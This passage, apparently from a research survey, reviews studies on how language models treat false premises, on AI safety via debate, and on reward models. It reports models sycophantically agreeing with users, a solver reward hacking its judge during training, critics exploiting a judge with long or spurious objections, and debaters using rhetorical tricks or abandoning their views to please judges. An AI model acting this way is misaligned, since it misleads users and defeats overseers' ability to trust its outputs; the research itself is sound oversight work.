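| Confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence separated right answers from the rest, but it was about the same for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones the model got wrong. The probe could tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Results were similar for the other four models.

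The probe's AUROC on SelfAware was between 0.97 and 0.99, but a classifier that saw only the words in each question reached 0.87. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware also come from different sources and concern different subjects, which makes the probe's score less impressive.

### A thousand real questions

CREPE removes most of that difference because its sound and unsound questions come from the same forum. About a quarter of them have a false presupposition. In July 2026 Wagner took 500 sound questions and 500 with false presuppositions, had the same five models answer each in a few words, and measured how well various signals picked out the false premises:

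| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the question has a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifier that sees only the question's words | 0.59 |
| Trained probe on activations | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.74–0.78 |

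The last method averages a model's activations on each kind of question, then measures how far a new question's activations lie along the line between the two averages.

The models were about as confident when they accepted a false premise as when they answered a sound question. Asking them directly whether a question was sound helped a little, except with Qwen2.5-3B, which classified nearly every question as sound and scored 0.43. Access to labelled examples doesn't explain why the two activation methods scored higher, because Wagner trained a classifier on confidence with the same labels and it scored only 0.50 to 0.58.

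A detector with an AUROC around 0.7 blocks many sound questions when it is set to catch most of those with false premises. Wagner set a threshold meant to keep a model from answering more than 15% of the questions with false premises. On the four models that passed a statistical check of this limit, the threshold let through only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in a separate test.

Wagner did not run semantic entropy, so the weakness of sampling on CREPE is an inference from how sampling works, not a measured result. All five models are small, and three ran in compressed form. CREPE's annotators had to make debatable judgments about what a question presupposes. The 24-token limit on answers may also matter, since people on this forum usually want a paragraph and correcting a false assumption takes space.

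### Premises that a model can use

The models in these tests may not have known that some premises were false. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) avoids this problem by testing a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, with the same falsehoods repeated in different wordings. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood, the model answered 18 of the 25 questions wrongly. With four other wordings, it made between one and four errors. Its knowledge of the facts was the same each time, so most of those 18 errors must have come from the wording.

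A model is less likely to question a premise that helps it reach an answer. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to school mathematics problems. When asked for a total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", one model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Four models called the problems unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise supplied a usable number.

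The price was invented, but nothing in the problem contradicted it, and $42 does follow from it. Madiraju accepts that the model may have been reasoning conditionally, as people do when someone says "given that". Madiraju also cites the philosopher David Lewis, who described in 1979 how listeners accommodate a speaker's presuppositions to keep a conversation going. (C. I. Lewis, who wrote about the witnesses, was a different philosopher.)

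This is a good defence when the premise comes from a user entitled to set the terms of the problem, but a weaker one when it comes from a web page or another program. It also doesn't apply to a second test, in which Madiraju put a wrong number into the middle of a worked solution. Gemma-4-E2B could have checked the number against the problem but flagged the error only 34% of the time.

### What reasoning improves

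Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they have a chance to examine the premise. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether they do. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and wrote or reused five queries for each. For the myth that goldfish forget everything within seconds, the mildest query would ask how long goldfish remember things. Stronger ones would express a belief in the myth or say that evidence supports it, and the strongest would demand an article, with citations, on why it is true.

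A judge model decided whether each response agreed with the claim. These results, for models available in December 2025, average over all five wordings:

| Model | False claims rejected, little or no reasoning | False claims rejected, with reasoning | True claims accepted, little or no reasoning | True claims accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
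| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but the models still failed to reject 26% to 42% of the false claims. With the strongest wording, they failed on 37% to 70%. That last range depends partly on how failure is defined, because a model that writes a supporting article has done what the user asked.

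Reasoning raised Qwen 3 8B's rejection rate for false claims by 12.5 points but lowered its acceptance rate for true ones by 7. Some of the improvement on false claims therefore came from the model disagreeing more often, whether or not the claim was true.

The researchers read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, to find out how the reasoning went wrong. The reasoning expressed doubt in 57% of them. In most of those, the model then made small factual errors while gathering evidence for the claim, and built on them until it reached a confident and coherent conclusion. In 43% of the 240 cases, the model left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. The researchers suggest that models assume users want agreement, and that rewarding models for pleasing users can strengthen this habit.

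### Scores for newer models

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 has 100 nonsense questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports results for models available around March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, Qwen 3.5 78%, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Some older or smaller models rejected only 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, but its lead is probably too large for that to explain.

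More reasoning did not reliably help on this benchmark, and it made several model families perform worse. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. Sathyanathan and colleagues' claims were different because a model could refute them by recalling the right fact. To reject a question about a made-up accounting method, a model has to conclude that the method does not exist.

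In Anthropic's own test of false premises, Claude Mythos Preview rejected them 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, lists no separate test of false premises. The card does report that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low.

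All the questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a program that replied "That question makes no sense" to everything would get a perfect score.

### When models dispute true premises

Wagner also tested a remedy, which was to instruct the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The test used 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones, and a strict rule for what counted as a challenge. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B challenged none of the questions. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of those with false premises and 57% of the sound ones. In one case it wrongly objected that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5-7B did worse, challenging 76% of the questions with false premises and 78% of the sound ones.

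When asked only whether a question had a false premise, Qwen2.5-7B instead tended to judge questions sound. The average probability it gave to a question being sound was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with false premises. The wording of the prompt changed how readily the model objected, but the model couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart very well with either wording.

Madiraju tried a different prompt, which told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, clarify or reject before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%. The share of contradictory questions that the model rejected also fell, from 30% to 5%.

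A model that rarely refuses sound questions may still make up answers to questions with false premises, so developers have to measure both errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a language model built into consumer devices refused only 0.7% of 150 sound questions but made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises. On the false-premise questions, a similar Gemma model made up answers about 26% of the time and a Llama model 13%.

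### One false premise in four

How much each error matters depends on how common false premises are. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE have one, compared with half in Wagner's test. The table applies Llama-3.1-8B's rates to 400 questions, 100 of them with a false premise. In the last row, the instruction to challenge is added only to questions that get a low score from the probe on the model's activations.

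| Policy | False premises challenged (of 100) | Sound questions challenged (of 300) | Justified share of challenges | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Instruction on every question | 74 | 171 | 30% | 197 |
| Instruction on a random 35% | 26 | 60 | 30% | 134 |
| Instruction when the probe flags a question | 42 | 42 | 50% | 100 |

Giving the instruction on every question nearly doubles the total number of false premises accepted and true ones disputed, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a false premise does more than 2.3 times as much harm as disputing a true one. The probe makes the challenges much more accurate, but at this base rate it does only as well as never challenging a premise.

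Wagner writes that the probe "triples challenge precision". Precision normally means the share of challenges that are justified, and by Wagner's figures that share rose from 56% to 75% in the balanced test, or from 30% to 50% when one premise in four is false.

The table also counts any challenge to a false premise as a success, even if the correction is wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B received the instruction with every question, only 39% of the false premises met with an explicit challenge that an entailment model judged correct. The entailment model probably missed some good corrections, so the true figure may be higher.

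### Why checking premises lowers accuracy

In ordinary use, fewer than one in four questions may contain a false premise. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false premises in about 13. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 21%. They note that it may be higher in medicine or law, where users know less.

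They then compared many ways of handling false premises on four benchmarks, using several small models and Gemini 3 Flash. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5. For a question with a false premise, 5 meant a clear and correct rebuttal. For a sound question, it meant a normal answer without needless doubts. If $V_F$ and $V_T$ are the average scores on the two kinds of question, the expected score in ordinary use is

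$$0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T.$$

A method that raised $V_F$ by the maximum of 4 points would therefore lower the expected score if it reduced $V_T$ by more than 0.6. In almost every comparison, methods that did better on false premises did worse on sound questions. Simply asking the model to answer the question gave the best expected score. That ranking gives a point the same value on either kind of question, which may be wrong for a medical chatbot if patients act on the false premises it accepts.

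Many of the methods list a question's presuppositions and check each one. Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the checking step by giving models presuppositions that they already knew to be true or false. These are some results for Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning, from August 2026:

| Presuppositions | Evidence | False ones rejected | True ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
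| Syn-QA² | None | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Syn-QA² | Four retrieved passages | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| Syn-QA² | Web search | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Cancer-Myth | None | 93.0% | 32.8% |
| Cancer-Myth | Web search | 96.0% | 31.0% |

Cancer-Myth contains questions that patients or relatives might ask about cancer. Gemini failed to accept about two-thirds of the true assumptions in these questions, even with web search. Extended reasoning lowered its acceptance rate further, to 20.7% with web search.

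Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject whatever they cannot verify. Their prompt may have encouraged this, because it allowed only "true" or "false" and had no option for "can't tell."

A model is also more likely to wrongly dispute a question that has several presuppositions, because rejecting any one of them is enough. With web search, Gemini accepted 76.3% of the true presuppositions in Syn-QA². If its errors were independent, a question with three true presuppositions would pass the check only 44% of the time.

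## Judging a debate from what the debaters say

A model that accepts a false premise has little reason to go back and question it. A second model might question it if finding errors earned a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game that offers such a reward. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each model states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
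3. The models take turns making statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one model wins, the other loses. Developers would use the judge's verdicts to train both models. After training, users would need only the answers from the second step, because each model should have learned to give answers it can defend.

The judge may know much less than the debaters. A judge who could never find the mistake in a ten-page proof may still be able to check the line a debater points to.

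### What ties winning to truth

The judge compares each answer with what the debaters said about it. The world affects the verdict only through what the debaters and the judge already know or can check. To connect winning with truth, Irving and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, they argue, both models will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither model could do better by changing only its own strategy.

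A debater who lies will lose only if the opponent knows the claim is a lie and shows this with evidence the judge can check, and the judge finds that evidence more convincing than the liar's reply. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a misleading argument may win in debates about which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy does more good.

An honest debater may also be unable to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the original proposal treated an argument the opponent couldn't refute as reliable proof. But a long argument can contain a mistake that neither side finds. Such arguments, which researchers call obfuscated, can win without being true.

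### Debates about a text

Irving and colleagues first tried debate on image classification, and in 2020 Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions. From 2022, researchers tested debate mainly on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The debaters can read the story but the judge can't, which imitates the gap in knowledge between an advanced model and a person. In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned each debater an answer, so one debater had to defend a wrong one.

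Two 2022 studies of debates with one or two turns of argument found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results with AI models as debaters.

In all the QuALITY experiments, the text defines the right answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), debaters quote passages from an article, and a program marks each quotation as verified if it matches the article word for word. The instructions tell the judge not to trust unverified quotations and tell debaters to point out when an opponent has no verified quotations.

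Suppose the article is the edited text about the first iPhone. One debater could quote "June 29, 1967", and the quotation would be verified. A debater who argued for 2007 would have nothing to quote, and the opponent would be instructed to point this out, so the rules would favour the false date.

These are sensible rules for questions about a story. The experiments measure how well a judge can learn what is in a text from two debaters who have read it, but they can't show whether debate would reveal that a text is false.

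Kenton and colleagues also tested debate without an article, on science, logic, mathematics and popular misconceptions. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and four models as judges, with 128 questions from each of nine datasets. On the three datasets with articles, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when it answered alone without the article. But every judge did better when it could read the article than when it judged a debate.

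On text questions without an article, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, the change for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged debates between copies of itself, did worse. Much of the success on reading questions therefore seems to come from the quotations, which give the judge information it would otherwise lack.

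Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. But consultancy was a weak baseline, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In a fairer comparison, the model chose which answer to defend. Judges then believed a consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

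### A verdict from the transcript alone

Some researchers tell judges to ignore what they know. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates on policy questions, such as whether countries should share one carbon market. Their prompt tells the judge models, "Base your decision solely on the arguments made within the debate text provided," and then forbids outside knowledge and opinions.

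The rule is meant to stop a judge from voting for its own opinions whatever the debaters say. But it also stops the judge from rejecting a false statement that nobody disputes. Prasad and Nguyen also told the debaters that specific dates and numbers count as the strongest evidence and that an unanswered argument counts as conceded. Under these instructions, a precise false date would help a debater unless the opponent knew the right one.

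The prompt is not entirely consistent, because judges are also asked to consider whether a cited source is generally reliable, which they could hardly do without outside knowledge.

Prasad and Nguyen did not use the verdicts for their main findings because the jury was unreliable. Its six members were unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates, and the side opposing the motion won 72% of the time, although the researchers had tried to write balanced motions. The debaters also judged their own performance poorly. In 62% of the debates, both finished more than 75% confident of winning.

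### When the passage is false

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested debate on false passages in *When to Trust Context*. They took 600 questions from ClashEval, whose developers had altered the answers in source documents, and paired half with sound passages and half with altered ones. The same model played both debaters and the judge. One debater defended the passage's answer, and the other defended the answer the model gave from memory. The judge saw the passage as well as the debate.

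These are the percentages of questions for which the final answer was true:

| Model | Sound passage: no debate | 1 round | 5 rounds | Altered passage: no debate | 1 round | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 70 | 96 | 42 | 57 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99 | 62 | 99 | 43 | 50 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 | 56 | 97 | 16 | 26 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 57 | 93 | 10 | 36 | 26 |
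| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99 | 37 | 90 | 9 | 24 | 17 |

After one round, judges often preferred the answer from memory, so they rejected some false passages but also many true ones. After five rounds, they trusted the passage much more, whether or not it was true.

For GPT-4o, the extra rounds raised accuracy by 26 points on sound passages and lowered it by 12 on altered ones, so they raise overall accuracy unless more than 68% of the passages are altered. But a long debate was not much better than no debate. Compared with no debate, GPT-4o's accuracy after a long debate was about three points lower on sound passages and about three points higher on altered ones, while Sonnet's was 18 points lower on altered passages and less than one point higher on sound ones.

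Sonnet's accuracy fell most over a long debate when the falsehoods were small. Between the first round and the fifth, it dropped from 47% to 3% on the smallest alterations, but only from 57% to 47% on the largest. One possible reason, which Zhou and colleagues did not test, is that the passage's defender can keep quoting it, while the opponent can only repeat a remembered answer.

Their remedy is to hide the passage from one debater, the critic, who sees only the question and the defender's arguments and tries to show that the passage is misleading. The defender argues that the passage is coherent and helpful. If the judge finds the passage reasonable, the system gives the passage's answer. Otherwise, it gives the model's own answer if the model's confidence is at least 0.90, and abstains if it is lower.

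Haiku benefited most from the remedy, getting 50% of altered passages right. GPT-4o got 55% right, Sonnet 48% and Llama 28%, all lower than their scores after one round of ordinary debate. But the remedy kept accuracy on sound passages between 91% and 96%, so it was better overall than a one-round debate. Sonnet's average accuracy on the two kinds of passage, however, was about a point lower than with no debate.

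The published percentages imply that a few questions are missing from the calculation for altered passages, perhaps because the system abstained on them. Counting those as wrong would probably lower the scores by only a few points. The effect of the hidden passage is harder to isolate because the main comparison introduces the confidence rule at the same time. Zhou and colleagues had no access to the Claude models' probabilities, so they measured those models' confidence by agreement among 16 repeated samples. By that measure, a wrong answer that a model gave consistently would still count as confident.

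### Human judges and contested claims

Debate did better in a study with human judges and evidence from outside the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific journal articles. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views on the disease and half had sceptical ones. Each judged a claim true or false, took part in three rounds with GPT-4o, and then judged the claim again.

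In the 448 debate sessions, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In another 448 sessions, a single consultant argued for a randomly chosen side, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views gained most from having two debaters. With one consultant, their accuracy fell from 63% to 56%. Both methods helped sceptics, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

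The random assignment of sides also matters here. By the researchers' counts, people chose the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it and 37% when the consultant argued against it. If people responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, the consultant would have to choose correctly about 70% of the time for their accuracy to match that of debate. Kenton and colleagues' model chose the right side on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

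A developer who only wants the highest accuracy might therefore do as well with one good adviser as with a debate. But someone supervising a model needs to notice when it is wrong, and people whose only adviser was wrong usually didn't notice.

Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters relevant reference sources and did not test false ones. Their result shows that debate can help people use good evidence on a subject they have strong opinions about.

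Shorter exchanges may not be enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read one argument for each answer. The 73% was not significantly different from the model's score alone. The researchers caution that these results are little evidence about longer debates.

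### A critic that finds wrong answers

The next two studies use problems from mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, where a program can check the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports tests in which one model proposed a solution and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. Hidden test cases or a target pattern determined whether it actually was.

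In three of five model pairs, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge, adding a critic cut the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy. The judge did not reject noticeably more right answers. In the other two pairs, both made up of smaller open-weight models, the critic made no significant difference.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by arguing that a pair succeeds only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. The explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to test it well.

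Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit. A reader of the researchers' later blog post objected that this was no longer adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. The experiment is indeed better evidence for getting a second opinion than for making two models compete.

### Training with an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues made the debaters compete in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and a critic, played by the same model as the solver, received the remaining share.

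Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers stayed about the same for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the true answers.

A gain of two points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more in practice, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of the extra stability may have come from slower training, since the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch.

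The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early runs its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every game. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but prevented more detailed explanations. The researchers think critics will probably exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

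### Persuasion without new evidence

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether people would favour a debater who used rhetorical tricks. In debates about four detective stories, one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The instructions required both sides to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which is the use of early information to steer a judgment.

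The 369 participants each judged one debate. On average, the tricks shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The shift could help either side, so it makes winning a less reliable sign of truth without always favouring the false side.

The average may overstate the problem for ordinary debates, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed at least one of six judge models' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the other. No single trick had a statistically significant effect on people. The researchers told the debaters to use the tricks, so the study can't show how often training would produce them, though the long-winded critic in the Gemini experiment suggests that training can.

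Liu and colleagues found a larger difference by speaking order. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the difference could be because the stories where it spoke first were easier.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 145 moral and political questions that have no agreed answer. The researchers first recorded which side each model consistently took, then had the models argue both sides. The models won more often when they defended their own view. This supports the assumption that lying is harder, if lying means arguing for something one doesn't believe.

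A separate test gave the opposite result. GPT-5, which did not see the debates, compared pairs of arguments in which the same model argued for and against its own view. It usually preferred the argument against the model's view, rating it clearer and more relevant. Claude 3.5 Haiku had judged the debates, so the contradiction may come from the judges rather than the two ways of judging. Since the questions have no right answers, neither test shows whether debate favours truth.

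The models also tended to choose whichever side would appeal to the judge. When told that the judge held opposing views, debaters often gave up their own position before the debate began. If both debaters did this, they could both accept the judge's mistake.

### A premise that both sides accept

Suppose two debaters must argue about when Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe, one for 1749 and the other for 1750. The judge can pick only a false answer. If a share $m$ of questions has no right answer among the two choices, and the right side wins with probability $t$ on the rest, then

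$$P(\text{winning answer is right}) = (1-m)\,t.$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $m = 0.25$, the winning answer is right 67.5% of the time. Better debaters could raise $t$, but that could not bring the figure above 75%.

A debater might still have a reason to attack the premise. Suppose the side arguing for 1750 has a 0.3 chance of winning. If it shows that Anne Frank was not Goethe's mother, both answers fail, and a judge who must choose one might toss a coin, which would raise that side's chance to 0.5. The judge would hear the truth but have to declare a false answer the winner, and a developer who trained on the verdict would reward that answer.

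Letting the judge answer "neither" would solve this problem if each debater then received half a point, because the weaker side, with its 0.3 chance of winning, would still gain by objecting. If both received nothing, the weaker side would give up that chance by objecting, so neither debater would have a reason to object.

A critic is freer to attack a false premise when it has no answer of its own to defend. In the Gemini training experiment, the critic got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, so it could do this without hurting its own case. But it might also attack true premises, as small models often did when Wagner told them to point out false ones, so the judge needs some way to check its objections.

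The critic also has to detect that the premise is false. If it does so with probability $k$, and the judge then accepts its objection with probability $j$, the debate exposes the premise with probability $kj$. With $k = 0.2$ and $j = 0.8$, that is 0.16. Making the critic more persuasive raises $j$ but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to detect the error, so the probability can't exceed $k$.

Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors. A model that always names aluminium as the lightest structural metal probably won't object when its copy does. A critic model from another developer may catch the error, since different models share only some of their self-consistent errors.

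Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made the closest measurement in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June blog post updating their study. They compared the judge's performance when the critic was right and when it was wrong. A wrong critic either endorses a false solution, so that both debaters share the error, or rejects a correct one. In one pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.90 with a right critic and 0.56 with a wrong one. In two other pairs, it fell from 0.88 to 0.47 and from 0.78 to 0.52.

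Some of the drop is probably because the questions critics get wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though the prompt told them to check the solution themselves. They add that the judge and critic always came from the same model family and may share weaknesses.

A shared document causes the same problem even when the debaters are unrelated models. If both debaters read that the first iPhone came out in 1967, and neither remembers otherwise, no rule about rewards will make them dispute it. Hiding the passage from the critic, as Zhou and colleagues did, helps only if the critic remembers the right date. If the event happened after the critic was trained, the critic would need a separate source, and the judge would need a reason to trust that source over the first.

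## Reward models and judges with a reference answer

Debating every answer, or asking a person to judge it, would make training very slow, so developers usually collect a limited number of verdicts and train a reward model to predict the rest. When a question has a known answer, developers can instead give a judge model that reference answer and ask whether the new answer matches it. The verdicts and reference answers both come from people or models that may have been wrong.

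### Training a reward model

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual method. For each prompt $x$, a judge compares two answers and chooses one, $y_c$, over the other, $y_r$. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}.$$

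Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\right).$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, it is 1.31. Training therefore raises the scores of whichever answers the judges chose.

Suppose judges compare the myth that goldfish forget everything within seconds with the truth that they can remember things for months, and 70% prefer the myth. If $d$ is the myth's score minus the truth's score, the average loss is

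$$0.7\log(1+e^{-d}) + 0.3\log(1+e^{d}),$$

which is lowest when $d = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Asking more judges of the same kind would make this estimate more precise, but the myth would still score higher. A program that picks the higher-scoring answer would then choose the myth every time, although 30% of the judges knew better.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this provides no direct signal about whether an answer is good in absolute terms. If both answers are false, the reward model learns to give the higher score to the one the judges preferred.

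This matters when developers use the scores to choose training data from many prompts at once. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models on people's ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. Some models learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt, while others also learned the average quality of each prompt's answers. In the larger of two sizes, the models that learned only differences ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). But when each model kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the answers kept by these models were rated 0.12 points lower than those kept by the others.

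Developers can also train on correctness labels. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, give the loss for this method. If $z_i$ is 1 for an answer labelled correct and 0 for one labelled incorrect, and $r$ is now between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$-\sum_i \left[z_i \log r(x_i,y_i) + (1-z_i)\log(1-r(x_i,y_i))\right].$$

The score then estimates the probability that an answer is labelled "correct". If a reward model can't tell 1,000 answers apart and 600 of them have that label, the best score it can give each one is 0.6. The reward model reads only the prompt and the answer, so it can recognise a wrong date only if the text or its stored knowledge reveals the error. It also learns any mistakes in the labels, whether the labels come from an answer key or from a majority vote among a model's own samples.

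Tests of reward models also need labels. For the factuality part of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each answer independently, kept the labels on which the models agreed, and spot-checked some examples. A reward model has to pick the accurate answer out of four, and the best of the leading models they list did so 87.2% of the time. If both labelling models repeated the same misconception, a reward model that judged the answer correctly would lose the point. For the mathematics part, the researchers started from majority votes but then checked every example by hand.

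### Scoring solutions without the question

Xu and colleagues tested how much reward models for mathematics depend on the question. They altered the models' input and measured the absolute change in their scores. Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and removing everything except the final answer changed them most. Putting random numbers into the question changed the scores more than deleting it did.

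They then had a model write several solutions to each problem and used the reward model's scores to pick one. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of problems. For the last column, the reward model scored each solution alongside a question from a different problem.

| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | With the question | Without it | With a mismatched question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
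| Skywork, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7B | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama, scores whole solutions | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama, scores each step | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that others have overstated how much these models understand the problem.

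The first row is weak evidence for this. Selection with the question raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose when the question was removed. On one of the four sets, MATH-500, accuracy was higher without the question (86.0% against 85.4%), a difference of three problems. The Llama models wrote worse solutions, which left more room for improvement. In the third row, selection raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so about 70% of the gain remained.

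That is still a large share, but a solution often repeats most of the problem. From a solution such as "the train travels at 60 km/h for 3 hours, so it covers 180 km", a reader can guess the question and check the arithmetic. The reader would miss an error only if the solution misstated the question, for instance by using 60 km/h when the speed in the question was 80. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how often solutions restate the problem, so this explanation is untested. It would account for the results even if the reward models understood the problems well.

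The results with mismatched questions are evidence against the strongest version of the researchers' conclusion. If the reward models ignored the question, a wrong question would have done no more harm than a missing one. Instead, it eliminated the whole benefit of selection for both Llama reward models. A perfect reward model would have done no better, because every candidate was a wrong answer to the question supplied, with no reason to prefer any of them. Likewise, changing the numbers in a problem usually makes the old solution wrong, so its score should change.

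The results fit a simpler description, in which these reward models check whether a solution matches the question and is internally consistent, and rely on the second check when the question is missing. Both checks are reasonable in mathematics, where the text of the problem determines the right answer, but neither would reveal a false statement in the question.

### When the reference answer is wrong

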